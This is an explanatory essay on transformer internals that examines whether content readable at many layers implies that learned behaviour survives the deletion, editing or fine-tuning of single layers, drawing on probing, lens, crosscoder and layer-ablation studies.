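# Redundancy across transformer layers and the robustness of learned behaviour

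## How a transformer carries meaning through its layers, and what redundancy could mean

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, picking one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a stack of similar processing stages called layers. Researchers can record the numbers that any layer outputs, and at many layers of the same model they can often work out from those numbers what the text is about or whether its tone is friendly.

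Some people infer from this that learned behaviour is robust. If the meaning of a text can be read at thirty layers, changing one leaves the other twenty-nine, so whatever the model has learned to do with that meaning should survive the change. A bolder version of the argument is that interaction patterns (the regular ways a model responds to people, such as its tone, its persona and how readily it defers or refuses) should also survive the updates developers make to a deployed model. Whether either conclusion follows depends on how the layers use each other's output and on what "redundant" means.

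### From tokens to a running sum

A transformer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the next steps in terms of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each layer reads that vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in, while the stream itself does no processing.

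A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, takes a weighted mix of what it reads there, and adds the mix to the stream at the current position. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write it as

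MLP(x) = g(x W_in) W_out

where W_in and W_out are tables of learned numbers and g is a simple non-linear function. On one common reading, each column of W_in is a detector for some pattern in the stream, and the matching row of W_out is the vector that the layer adds when the pattern turns up. After the last layer, one more table converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

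Put the two parts together and the whole stack comes down to one rule. If x(i) is the vector that layer i receives, and c(i) is the contribution of layer i (its attention output plus its MLP output), then

x(i+1) = x(i) + c(i)

and, applying the rule again and again from the bottom of the stack,

x(n) = x(0) + c(0) + c(1) + … + c(n−1).

The final vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added. For some purposes, these contributions can be treated separately. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, use the sum to measure how much each component adds directly to the score of the next token. But the contributions are not independent. Each c(i) is computed from x(i), which already contains every earlier contribution, so changing c(5) may change c(6), c(7) and all the later ones. Most of the problems with the robustness argument come from this dependence.

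The sum also doesn't record which layer added what. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that in a standard transformer, features from many layers back are "still present in the sum, but are no longer individually addressable". Layer 30 can't read layer 3's output separately, only what remains of it in the sum after the layers in between have added theirs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

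GPT-3 has 96 layers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI's report on its model family, gives 61 layers for the larger model, V4-Pro, and a vector of 7,168 numbers as the input to each layer. The V4 models depart from the plain sum by keeping four coupled streams per position, which a learned mixing step recombines at each layer. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) replaces the plain sum with a learned weighted mixture of earlier outputs, which each attention or MLP part receives as its input. The plain sum still describes GPT-2, Llama 3, Gemma and the other open model families that Patrawala, Feng and colleagues examined in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

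### Directions, activations and weights

How does a list of several thousand numbers hold a concept such as "this person is upset"? The usual working answer is the linear representation hypothesis: a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of the residual stream, and the concept is present to the extent that the vector points that way. If v is a vector of length 1 along the direction, the strength of the concept at layer i is the dot product s(i) = v·x(i). Because the stream is a sum, the strength is a sum too:

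s(i+1) = s(i) + v·c(i).

Each layer strengthens the concept, weakens it, or leaves it unchanged. The simplest probe is a classifier that researchers train to find v and measure s(i).

Since all layers share one stream, a direction that researchers find at one layer can also be meaningful at others. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) uses this point to justify analysing a single direction across the whole model. However, modern transformers rescale the vector before each part of a layer reads it, as Ferrando and colleagues explain. A concept's effect on a later layer therefore depends on its strength relative to the size of the whole vector, so three units of "upset" have less effect once the rest of the stream has grown.

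*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase "distributed representation" to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others on how a concept can be spread across many units of a network. A direction in a space of 7,168 dimensions is usually distributed in this sense, since it has a small component along most of the coordinates. This suggests that losing one coordinate would do little harm. It doesn't suggest the same about losing a layer, because a single layer can write the entire direction.

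We also need to distinguish activations from weights. Activations are the numbers the model computes afresh for each input: the residual stream, the outputs of the heads, and the values inside the MLP. Weights are the entries of W_in, W_out and the corresponding attention tables. Training sets them, and they stay fixed until someone retrains or edits the model.

The argument began with the observation that, while a model processes an angry email, the anger can be read from its activations at layers 10, 20 and 30. A tendency to answer angry emails calmly lies in the weights, as a rule for turning one set of activations into another, and it remains there when the model is switched off. Since an update changes the weights, evidence about where the content of a text appears in the activations is at best indirect evidence about how an update would affect a behaviour.

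### Three things that go by the name of redundancy

*Group-SAE* (2024) describes information in language models as "shared and rather redundant across nearby layers". The paper aims to extract features with less computation by training one feature extractor for a group of layers instead of one for each. The loose wording is adequate for that purpose, because one extractor will do for two neighbouring layers if their snapshots look alike. Working out what would survive damage requires a more precise description, because at least three different arrangements produce similar snapshots.

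The simplest form of redundancy is carried content. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a concept written once stays there in every later layer unless one of them actively deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues explain. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work by Balagansky and others in which most features of the residual stream stay relatively unchanged from layer to layer. This is what one would expect if content were normally carried forward. A concept that can be read at thirty layers may therefore have been written only once.

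Information does not always persist, though. Elhage and colleagues already suspected that some neurons do "memory management", reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Patrawala and colleagues found a more widespread effect when they compared the contributions of adjacent layers on about 100,000 tokens. They measured how far the two vectors point the same way, on a scale from 1 (same direction) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposite). In five of seven model families, adjacent layers averaged around −0.2, which is far from chance for vectors of this length. Layer i+1 routinely cancels part of what layer i has just written. Some directions disappear almost entirely, while others come out stronger. A snapshot at any one layer therefore includes both content that will last and content that the next layer is about to remove.

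The robustness argument needs duplicated content, where two or more layers compute the same concept independently, from different evidence or by different routes, and each would go on writing it if the other were gone. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, reserve the word "redundancy" for roughly this, several layers performing similar or overlapping computations. Independence is hard to establish, since the later layer may write the concept only because it reads it from the earlier one. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found this kind of dependence: models write features into small subspaces of the residual stream, and the later layers that read them there lose that input if the writing is removed.

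Lad and colleagues separately list self-repair, in which later components offset part of the damage when an earlier one is missing. It differs from duplication because the extra contribution appears only after the damage, so the intact model may contain no second copy.

Of the three, only duplication and self-repair protect against the loss of the layer that writes the information. Carrying protects only against the loss of a layer that was never involved. This is useful and may explain a good deal of the robustness that people observe, but it is much less protection than the argument is meant to establish.

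### Four ways to modify one layer

"A change to one layer" is as loose a phrase as "redundant". It covers at least four operations.

*Deleting the layer.* The experimenter sets c(i) to zero, so that x(i+1) = x(i), and runs the rest of the model as usual. This is zero ablation, the method of Lad and colleagues, and transformers can often still work after losing a whole middle layer this way. Other ablations replace the missing output with its average over many inputs, or with its value on some different input. The choice of replacement can greatly change the result. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on the mixing step between the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model. Switching off mixing in layers 0 to 21 raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 41%, but freezing each mixer in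 those layers at its average setting raised it by only 0.2%. The model's predictions therefore depend on those mixers, but hardly on how the mixers respond to the particular token.

*Altering a layer's activations* means changing the numbers that leave the layer during a run, without changing its weights. The effect ends when the run ends. Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction, so that x(i+1) = x(i) + c(i) + αv. Erasure subtracts whatever lies along that direction. Erasure at layer 12 removes the concept from the stream at that point, including everything that layers 0 to 11 have put there, so it is not a milder version of deleting layer 12.

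*Editing a layer's weights* means changing some entries of, say, W_out, usually to alter one fact or association without affecting anything else. From then on, the layer writes something different whenever the relevant pattern occurs in any input.

*Training it alone.* Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a narrower set of examples. It can change a single layer while the weights of all the others stay fixed. Training then adjusts that layer's weights to reduce the error on the new examples, and the layer may end up writing vectors that it never wrote before. The layers after it keep their weights but receive a different stream, so their contributions change as well.

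Deleting a layer only removes what that layer was contributing, while the other operations can add something new to the stream or cancel what other layers put there. A model whose behaviour barely changes when a layer is deleted may therefore still behave very differently when that layer's output is replaced with something else.

### A toy model

This invented example follows one concept, "the user is upset", through a 20-layer model. When the concept applies, layer 5 adds 3 units of it to the stream, and layers 9 and 14 add 1 unit each. No other layer adds or removes any. The model answers gently if at least 2 units remain after the last layer.

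In the intact model, a probe finds the concept after each of the sixteen layers from layer 5 onwards. It reads 3 units at first, 4 after layer 9, and 5 after layer 14. These readings are the baseline for the deletions that follow.

| Case (invented numbers) | After layer 5 | After layer 9 | After layer 14 | Gentle answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
| Layer 12 deleted | 3 | 4 | 5 | Yes |
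| Layer 5 deleted; 9 and 14 compute the concept independently | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes, just |
| Layer 5 deleted; 9 and 14 merely react to layer 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Layer 5 deleted; 9 is independent and doubles its output in response, 14 is independent | 0 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Deleting layer 12 has no effect, even though a probe would have found the concept there at a strength of 4, because layer 12 was only passing it along. Deleting layer 5 removes 3 of the 5 units in one version of the model and all 5 in another. Before the deletion, every probe at every layer gives the same reading in both versions, so further probing of the intact model on these inputs, however accurate, would not tell them apart.

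The last row is the self-repair case. The behaviour survives here too, so an experimenter who looked only at the answer couldn't distinguish self-repair from plain duplication. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to measure what layer 9 writes with and without layer 5.

Although the model can lose layer 12 without any effect, a small modification at that layer can abolish the behaviour. Suppose the experimenter leaves layer 12 in place but erases the concept from the stream at its output. The 4 units that layers 5 and 9 supplied drop to 0, layer 14 adds at most 1, and the model no longer gives the gentle answer. Or suppose a developer fine-tunes only layer 12, on examples of curt replies, and it learns to write −4 units of the concept. This cancels the 4 units from the earlier layers, so the result is the same, with at most 1 unit at the end.

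### The inference as four premises

With the vocabulary in place, the argument from readability to robustness comes apart into four premises:

1. The content is readable at many layers.
2. What is readable at those layers is a set of independent copies.
3. The behaviour can run on any one of the copies.
4. The modification touches only one of them.

If all four hold, the behaviour survives. Each needs its own kind of evidence, but people often cite results that support one as if they supported all four.

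Probes and other readings of hidden states can test the first premise well, but the toy model shows that they can't test the second. Years of probing research catalogued what information is present in network activations, and Barez and colleagues make the general point that one has to be careful about what to infer from its presence.

Testing the second premise requires deletion or component ablation, which means removing something and measuring how the other layers respond. Similarity between layers is not a substitute for this test. Zhao and colleagues say of their own measurements that weak routing or near-absent mixing does not establish that a part is functionally redundant until someone removes it and checks the model's performance. Even if a behaviour survives the removal of a layer, that layer may never have mattered, another layer may have duplicated its function, or a later one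 may have compensated. An experiment that records only the final answer cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The third premise depends on what the behaviour uses. A concept can be readable at a layer even if nothing downstream uses it. A copy may also be real but too weak. In the toy model with independent layers, layers 9 and 14 together preserve the gentle answer, but neither could do so alone. A copy can also come too late. If the decision to answer gently happened at layer 11, deleting layer 5 would leave only 1 unit at that point, because the copy at layer 14 would not yet have been added. The most direct test is to erase or add a concept, at one layer or at many, and observe the behaviour, because this manipulates the content itself.

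Unlike the other premises, the fourth describes the modification rather than the model. The inference from single layers to model updates is also weakest here. Weight edits and single-layer training can confine the change in *weights* to one layer and show how far the effects of a local change can spread, though erasure at layer 12 has already shown that a single layer does not necessarily correspond to a single copy of the content. An ordinary fine-tune may change every layer at once. Replacing the model with a newly trained one discards the old weights and every copy of the content they held. Only comparisons between model versions provide evidence about replacement.

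The conclusion could still be true even if the premise is false. An interaction pattern could survive an update because the developer trained the new version on similar examples, or because the update was unrelated to the pattern. In either case, the pattern would be robust for reasons unrelated to the number of layers at which a probe can read a sentence.

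## Reading the same content at many layers

The claim that the same content is readable at many layers is the best-supported step of the robustness argument, largely because it is easy to test. Researchers run an unaltered model on some text, record the residual stream after each layer and analyse the recordings. The claim holds for many kinds of content, at least over a long stretch of layers. The recordings reveal much less about how many times the model has written that content to the residual stream.

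### Probing one layer at a time

To probe a layer, researchers start with texts whose labels they already know, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. They run each text through the model, save the vector x(i) at some token position, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the saved vector. The usual classifier is logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x(i) + b)))

where p is the predicted probability that the review is positive. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the model alone, so w serves as a rough estimate of the direction along which the model encodes the property. The researchers score the probe on texts it hasn't seen, then start again at the next layer with a fresh w and b.

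In a well-known early study, *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020), Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues probed BERT, which has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers and is small by today's standards. They trained a probe on each layer, counting the input vectors as a thirteenth, and compared it with a probe that received all 13 vectors joined end to end. They considered a layer redundant for a task if its probe reached 99% of the joint probe's accuracy.

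| BERT probe accuracy (%) | Input vectors | Layer 2 | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | All 13 together | Layers reaching 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 89.6 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 2 to 12 |
| Splitting text into phrases | 77.5 | 91.0 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 94.6 | 4 to 11 |
| Sentiment | 50.9 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 8 to 12 |
| Inference between sentences (MNLI) | 31.8 | 45.0 | 71.6 | 82.0 | 81.7 | 11 and 12 |
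| Inference, smaller dataset (RTE) | 52.7 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 66.1 | 69.3 | None |

Grammar can be read at many layers, but this is much less true of what one sentence implies about another. Dalvi and colleagues also measured how many layers, counting up from the input and using all their vectors together, were needed to come within about 1% of the full score. The input vectors and the first two layers were enough for parts of speech, while six of the seven sentence-level tasks needed 12 or all 13 of the vectors. This may be partly because, for the sentence-level tasks, the researchers first fine-tuned BERT and then probed a single marker token. This fine-tuning trains the model to produce its answer at that token after the last layer.

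When a property reaches the 99% mark, the layers that reach it are consecutive. Both carrying and repeated independent writing would produce this pattern. Dalvi and colleagues warn that two layers with equally accurate probes need not be identical or represent the knowledge in a similar way. In XLNet, a model of similar size, sentence-level content became readable earlier, which they explained by saying that the network learns it early and passes it on to all later layers. They count this as redundancy, but in the terms used here it is carried content, which one layer writes and many layers read.

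In the part-of-speech row, a probe scores 89.6% on the input vectors, before any layer has run. Most English words have one usual part of speech, so a probe that can recognise a word can learn its tag from the 150,000 training tokens. At this stage BERT contributes only a distinct vector for each word. Since the stream carries word identity upwards, much of what a probe can read at layer 10 may be lightly processed input. BERT's layers do produce the gain from 89.6% to 96.3%, but that gain doesn't show that anything in BERT uses the tags.

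Larger and more recent models show a different profile. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's output as a summary of the text on 32 text classification, clustering and ranking tasks. Their models included the Pythia and Llama 3 transformers as well as Mamba, which has no attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

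To find out what changes with depth, they measured how widely a text's token vectors spread. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of those vectors along their main axes, and pₖ is each variance's share of the total, the measure is the entropy

S = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

which is low when a few axes account for nearly everything. (Strictly, the λs are eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the tokens, without first subtracting the average.) In Pythia the entropy dips sharply in the middle layers. In BERT it stays high throughout, and Mamba's curve is flatter than Pythia's. Image models gave a clue to the cause: one that predicts the next patch of a picture has the same dip, while four trained in other ways don't, so Skean and colleagues attribute it to training on next-piece prediction. The drop also appears mainly at the points where a component's output joins the stream, and only mildly in the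 output itself.

This only partly supports the robustness argument. A middle layer holds a great deal of readable meaning, but the representations at different layers are not interchangeable. A behaviour that had to fall back on what is readable near the final layers would often be using a poorer version of that meaning.

### How similar neighbouring layers are

A probe compares layers with respect to one label. Measures of representational similarity compare them over all the recorded variation at once. The most common is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment. Take T tokens and stack their vectors at one layer into a table X with T rows, and their vectors at another layer into a table Y. Subtract the average from every column. Then

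CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two layers arrange the tokens in the same pattern and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Rotating all the vectors of one layer, or multiplying them all by the same number, makes no difference.

Dalvi and colleagues computed CKA on roughly 44,000 tokens and found that adjacent layers of BERT and XLNet were highly similar, apart from the last pair. They took high similarity as a sign of redundancy, but in a network that adds each layer's output to a running sum, adjacent layers will look similar almost regardless of what they compute. With a single number per token, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two layers. If layer i+1 adds something that is uncorrelated with the running sum and has a tenth of its variance, the squared correlation between the sum before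 and after is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, even though the layer added only new information.

So a high CKA shows that a layer's contribution is small compared with the residual stream it is added to, or that it mostly rescales that stream, but not that two layers perform the same function. Patrawala and colleagues found that adjacent layers tend to oppose each other, so the residual stream can be nearly the same after each of two layers even when they write partly opposite vectors.

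The same caution applies to individual neurons, which Dalvi and colleagues define as the single coordinates of each layer's vector. They grouped BERT's 9,984 coordinates by how strongly they correlated, kept one at random from each group, and retrained the probes. They could discard 85% of the coordinates without losing accuracy. In a stricter grouping, about 95% of the groups came from one layer or from adjacent ones. Apart from rescaling, coordinate 200 after layer 7 is coordinate 200 after layer 6 plus whatever layer 7 added, so carrying values forward would by itself produce many such correlations between adjacent layers. The 85% figure applies only to the probes, because they did not remove those coordinates from BERT while it was running.

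### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Probes need labels. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, doesn't, because it uses the model's own output table. Normally a transformer applies that table, W_U, only to the final vector x(n), after rescaling it. The logit lens applies both steps early:

LogitLens(x(i)) = Norm[x(i)] W_U

This amounts to setting every contribution from layer i onwards to zero. In GPT-2, the readings get steadily closer to the model's final prediction with depth, as if each layer were refining a guess about the next token.

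The method fails in other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that in BLOOM and a small OPT model, the method's top prediction at more than half the layers was often the token the model had just read. In one example with GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced nothing sensible before layer 21. These failures occur because layers don't all encode information the same way. The pattern of variation in the residual stream drifts with depth, and the final layer often differs sharply from the ones below it, so applying the output table to earlier vectors gives misleading predictions.

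Belrose and colleagues therefore gave each layer a translator, a table A_i and an offset b_i that convert its vectors into the form the last layer uses:

TunedLens_i(x(i)) = LogitLens(A_i x(i) + b_i)

Belrose and colleagues froze the model and trained each translator to match the model's own final predictions. This makes the lens less likely to learn something the model hasn't, which is a risk for probes trained on outside labels. The tuned lens gave sensible readings where the logit lens had failed, and the readings tended to improve smoothly from layer to layer. They also identified the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing them tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. This intervention gives better evidence that the model uses those directions than any probe accuracy does.

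A translator that Belrose and colleagues trained at one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked at nearby layers with a modest loss, which grew as the layers' patterns of variation diverged. This fits a single representation that is carried forward and slowly re-encoded. Separate copies at each layer wouldn't need to show this pattern, although the result doesn't rule out some duplication. Lens readings also improve with depth. If layer 12 already held a complete copy of what layer 30 holds, a good lens should be able to read it just as accurately at layer 12, but it generally can't.

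Belrose and colleagues also tested their translators on an updated model. They copied the translators they had trained on LLaMA 13B, which merely continues text, to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, and kept Vicuna's own output table. On a set of conversations, the copied translators did about as well as ones trained on Vicuna itself, and on general text they were worse by at most 0.3 bits per byte. Fine-tuning had hardly changed the internal encoding, but it had changed how the model responds to people, from continuing a document to answering as an assistant. Content can evidently stay readable in the same form while the interaction pattern changes, so its readability is not good evidence that the pattern is stable.

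### Following features up the stack

The methods so far all compare whole layers or test for something the researcher chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders instead learn their features from the recorded vectors. These features form a large dictionary of directions, such that each vector is approximately a sum of a few of them, and many of the directions match concepts people recognise. However, the directions in one layer's dictionary are not automatically matched to those in the next layer's, so researchers have built versions that span many layers.

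*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) introduces a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary from the vectors at every layer, treating each layer's vector as a separate example. A feature that is active from layer 10 to layer 20 then has the same dictionary entry at each of those layers. In larger models, the vectors at adjacent layers were more similar, and a typical feature was active at more layers. Because every layer shares one set of directions, this design works best when a concept keeps its direction across layers. The drift that Belrose and colleagues found limits how far that holds.

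Crosscoders relax the assumption. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced them in what they describe as a preliminary research note from the AI company Anthropic. In outline, a crosscoder reads all the layers together and gives each feature a single strength,

f = ReLU(Σ E(i) x(i) + b)

where E(i) is a learned table for layer i and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It then reconstructs each layer's vector from f with a separate table D(i), so one feature can point in different directions at different layers. The method also works on other families of related recordings. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features through successive snapshots of a model in training.

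Balagansky and others found that "most" features change little from one layer to the next, but most features could still disappear well before the top of a deep model. If 95% of features survived each step, a figure chosen only for illustration, about 60% of the original set would remain after 10 layers and about 21% after 30.

The count also depends on what it means for a feature to be present at a layer. In an ordinary crosscoder, the reconstruction tables spread each feature's weight evenly over the layers, so features look thoroughly distributed. *fmxcoders*, a paper that proposes a modified crosscoder, instead measured which layers' vectors determine a feature's strength, and found that on average only one or two do. The paper attributes this to the standard method's failure to capture features that span layers, so the result doesn't prove that the concepts themselves are local. But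 the same dictionary can show features spanning nearly all layers on one measure and only one or two on the other. A percentage of persistent or short-lived features is therefore meaningful only for a given measure, threshold and number of layers.

### Dropping a layer from the classifier

A recent experiment seems at first to bear more directly on the robustness argument, because it leaves layers out. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried to detect whether a model had probably seen a passage during training, using only its internal states. This concerns the model's history with a text rather than the text's meaning, but the logic of the test is the same.

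Researchers gave nine Llama, Mistral and Qwen models short Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017 and half from after February 2018. They ran each model once with the passage in its prompt and once without. At each selected layer, they subtracted one run's vector at the last token from the other's and measured how far the difference extended along the direction in which such differences varied most. This gave one number per layer, or 10 to 23 per model, which a classifier used to distinguish earlier passages from later ones. They scored the classifier by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen earlier passage above a randomly chosen later one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across the models, while methods based only on the probability the model assigned to the text scored no better than 0.60.

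In four of the models, Yu and colleagues then removed one layer's number at a time and retrained the classifier. This lowered the classifier's score by at most 0.006 and sometimes raised it, by up to 0.069. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the layer that had been most informative alone raised the score most. Yu and colleagues conclude that the encoding is redundant.

Removing one layer's features has little effect on the classifier because the other layers' features carry much the same content. The remaining features come from the same forward pass, in which the omitted layer still ran and wrote its usual output. Yu and colleagues say their analysis tests "feature-space redundancy, not causal necessity".

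Each layer also doesn't seem to hold a full copy of the signal. Across the nine models, the classifier that used all the layers beat the best single layer by 0.135 on average. If every layer had carried the complete signal in usable form, one would have done about as well as all of them. The layers look more like a set of noisy measurements, where pooling helps a lot and no single measurement is essential. Some of that noise comes from the method, which reduces each layer to one number and so discards most of its information. Probes on the fuller hidden states scored above 0.9 in most of the cases Yu and colleagues tried.

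They also intervened on the model itself, adding random noise to the output of layer 6 in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct during the run. The noise had a tenth of the spread of the layer's own activations, yet the AUC fell from 0.948 to 0.648. Leaving out any one layer's number had lowered the AUC by at most 0.006. Removing a number deletes one column from the classifier's table, whereas noise at layer 6 passes into every layer above and can corrupt nearly all the columns.

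The same amount of noise had much less effect at layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B, where it moved the AUC from 0.957 to 0.956. Yu and colleagues took this as a sign that the information was spread over a block of layers. When they added stronger noise to layers 25 to 31 together, the AUC fell by 0.021. Position may explain much of this, because noise at layer 28 can't alter the readings the classifier still had from the layers below it. Position isn't the whole explanation, though, because weak noise at layer 5 of Mistral-7B did no harm either.

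In another test, Yu and colleagues replaced the last token's vector at one layer with the vector from the run without the passage, and the AUC changed by less than 0.01. The passage was still in the prompt, so attention in later layers could fetch the information again from the other tokens' vectors. A model may therefore recover from damage at one position because the evidence is available at others, even if no two layers do the same work.

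### Telling carried content from duplicated content

Researchers can learn somewhat more from observation if, besides probing the stream, they record each layer's contribution c(i) and measure the concept there, as v·c(i). In the toy model of the previous section, this would show that layers 5, 9 and 14 write "the user is upset" and that layer 12 only passes it on. If only one layer writes a concept, the concept has no duplicate, and researchers can establish this without an intervention. The measurement has to allow for drift, however, because a layer that re-encodes the concept in a new direction looks like a second writer, even though it can write the concept only if the first layer has already written it.

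When several layers write the concept, the later ones may or may not depend on the earlier ones. Errors can help distinguish these cases. Suppose layer 5 writes "friendly" in response to a sarcastic "thanks a lot", but layer 9 writes "upset" because it uses a complaint from two sentences before. Layer 9 can't simply be copying layer 5. If both layers write "friendly", we can't tell whether layer 9 depends on layer 5, since the same words may have caused each error separately.

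| What the researcher does | One writer, content carried | Independent duplicates | Later layer reacts to the earlier one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes the stream at each layer | Readable from the writer upwards | The same | The same |
| Measures each layer's contribution | One layer writes the concept | Several do | Several do |
| Finds inputs the first writer gets wrong | The error carries upwards | Later writers may get it right | Later writers tend to repeat the error |
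| Deletes the first writer | The concept disappears | Later contributions continue | Later contributions disappear |

Only the deletion cleanly separates all three arrangements. It can also reveal self-repair, in which a later contribution grows after the deletion, an effect that recordings of the intact model cannot show.

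## Deleting, swapping and reordering whole layers

Early deletion experiments seemed to support the robustness argument, because many transformers predict the next token nearly as well with a middle layer missing. Later studies tested models with deleted layers on harder tasks, such as writing out the solution to a maths problem, and found that removing a single layer could ruin the result.

### Counting paths through the network

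Veit, Wilber and Belongie suggested a reason for this tolerance in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), a year before the first transformer. An ensemble is a group of models that pool their answers. To see why one deep network might resemble a group of shallow ones, write out the residual stream after two layers, with each contribution as a function of what the layer reads:

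x(2) = x(0) + c₀(x(0)) + c₁(x(0) + c₀(x(0)))

In a two-layer transformer, information can travel from the input to the output by four routes: around both layers, through layer 0 only, through layer 1 only, or through both. Each extra layer doubles the number of routes, so a model with n layers has 2ⁿ, or about 4.3 billion for 32 layers. Deleting one layer removes half of them. A network without a residual stream has only one route, so deleting any layer removes it.

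The route count shows why deleting a layer need not be fatal, but it can't be used to predict the damage. The first layer is less dispensable than the fifteenth, even though every layer lies on exactly half of the routes. The routes also aren't independent. Layers are non-linear, so layer 1's output for x(0) + c₀ is generally not the sum of its outputs for x(0) and c₀ separately.

### Removing or swapping one layer

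Lad and colleagues tested the idea on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, ranging from 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and from 12 to 48 layers. They deleted each layer one at a time and, in separate runs, swapped each pair of neighbours so that layer i+1 ran before layer i. They did not fine-tune the models afterwards. Belrose and colleagues had proposed replacing a deleted layer's output with its average, but Lad and colleagues replaced it with zero to keep the deletions consistent with the swaps.

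Their simplest measure was how often the altered model's top prediction for the next token agreed with the original's. They also calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y) / q(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the original model gives to token y and q(y) the probability that the altered model gives it. The result is zero if the two agree on every token, and it grows as they diverge.

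The models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions. That range can't include deleting the first layer, which was catastrophic in every model and spread the probability thinly over many tokens. Changes near the end also did more harm than changes in the middle, and in some models swapping the last two layers was about as bad as deleting the first. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed the same pattern.

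Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the token lookup. It converts the raw token vectors into the form that all later layers read, so deleting it leaves those layers without suitable input. In the toy model's terms, the first layer is a sole writer whose output the stream carries to all later layers.

For the rest of the stack they propose four stages:

| Stage | Proposed work | Some of the evidence |
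|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join word fragments and names into units | Early attention heads look mostly at nearby tokens; one in Pythia 2.8B moves information to the last token of a multi-token word |
| Feature engineering | Build up features of meaning | Probes for word sense do best near the middle, where logit-lens predictions are still vague |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | From about halfway, neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common |
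| Residual sharpening | Remove poor candidates | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens dominate the last few layers |

The boundaries are approximate, several stages can overlap within one layer, and individual tokens may not follow the average pattern. Still, the scheme suggests why models tolerate changes to their middle layers. If several neighbouring layers all promote the same few candidates, removing one weakens their combined effect but doesn't change which candidates they promote.

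Lad and colleagues found direct support for this when they trained probes to predict, from 32 neurons, whether the next token would end in "-ing". Neurons that raise scores did better in groups than any of them did alone, as one would expect if each supplied part of the evidence. This comes closer to showing duplicated content than probing the residual stream does, because it measures what separate components compute, though all 32 neurons may still depend on the same earlier layer.

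Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that some operations commute, meaning they give the same result in either order, though they say this needs more experiments. It also suggests that the deleted layer was doing something useful, since removing a superfluous layer would have done no more harm than moving it. Self-repair may also be masking part of the damage.

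### Running the middle layers in the wrong order

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged many layers at once in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers of a transformer to a line of painters who pass a canvas along, each adding a few strokes or none. If the painters share a style, they could receive the canvas early or out of order and still produce a recognisable picture.

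The experiments mainly used Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. The researchers left the first few and last few layers alone and changed how the layers between them ran, applying each change to progressively more layers. For Llama, they rescaled each benchmark so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1. They never retrained Llama, but BERT's standard evaluation includes fine-tuning, which gave it a chance to adapt to the changes. The Llama results are therefore the cleaner test of robustness.

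| Treatment of the middle block | Result |
|---|---|
| Skip it | Gradual decline |
| Run it in reverse order | Gradual decline, milder than skipping |
| Run it in random order | Milder still |
| Run all its layers side by side on the same input and average the outputs | Milder than skipping, worse than reversing; word problems in maths collapse |
| Do the same three times over, feeding the average back in | Among the mildest of all |
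| Replace every layer in it with a copy of the central one | By far the worst, soon down to guessing |

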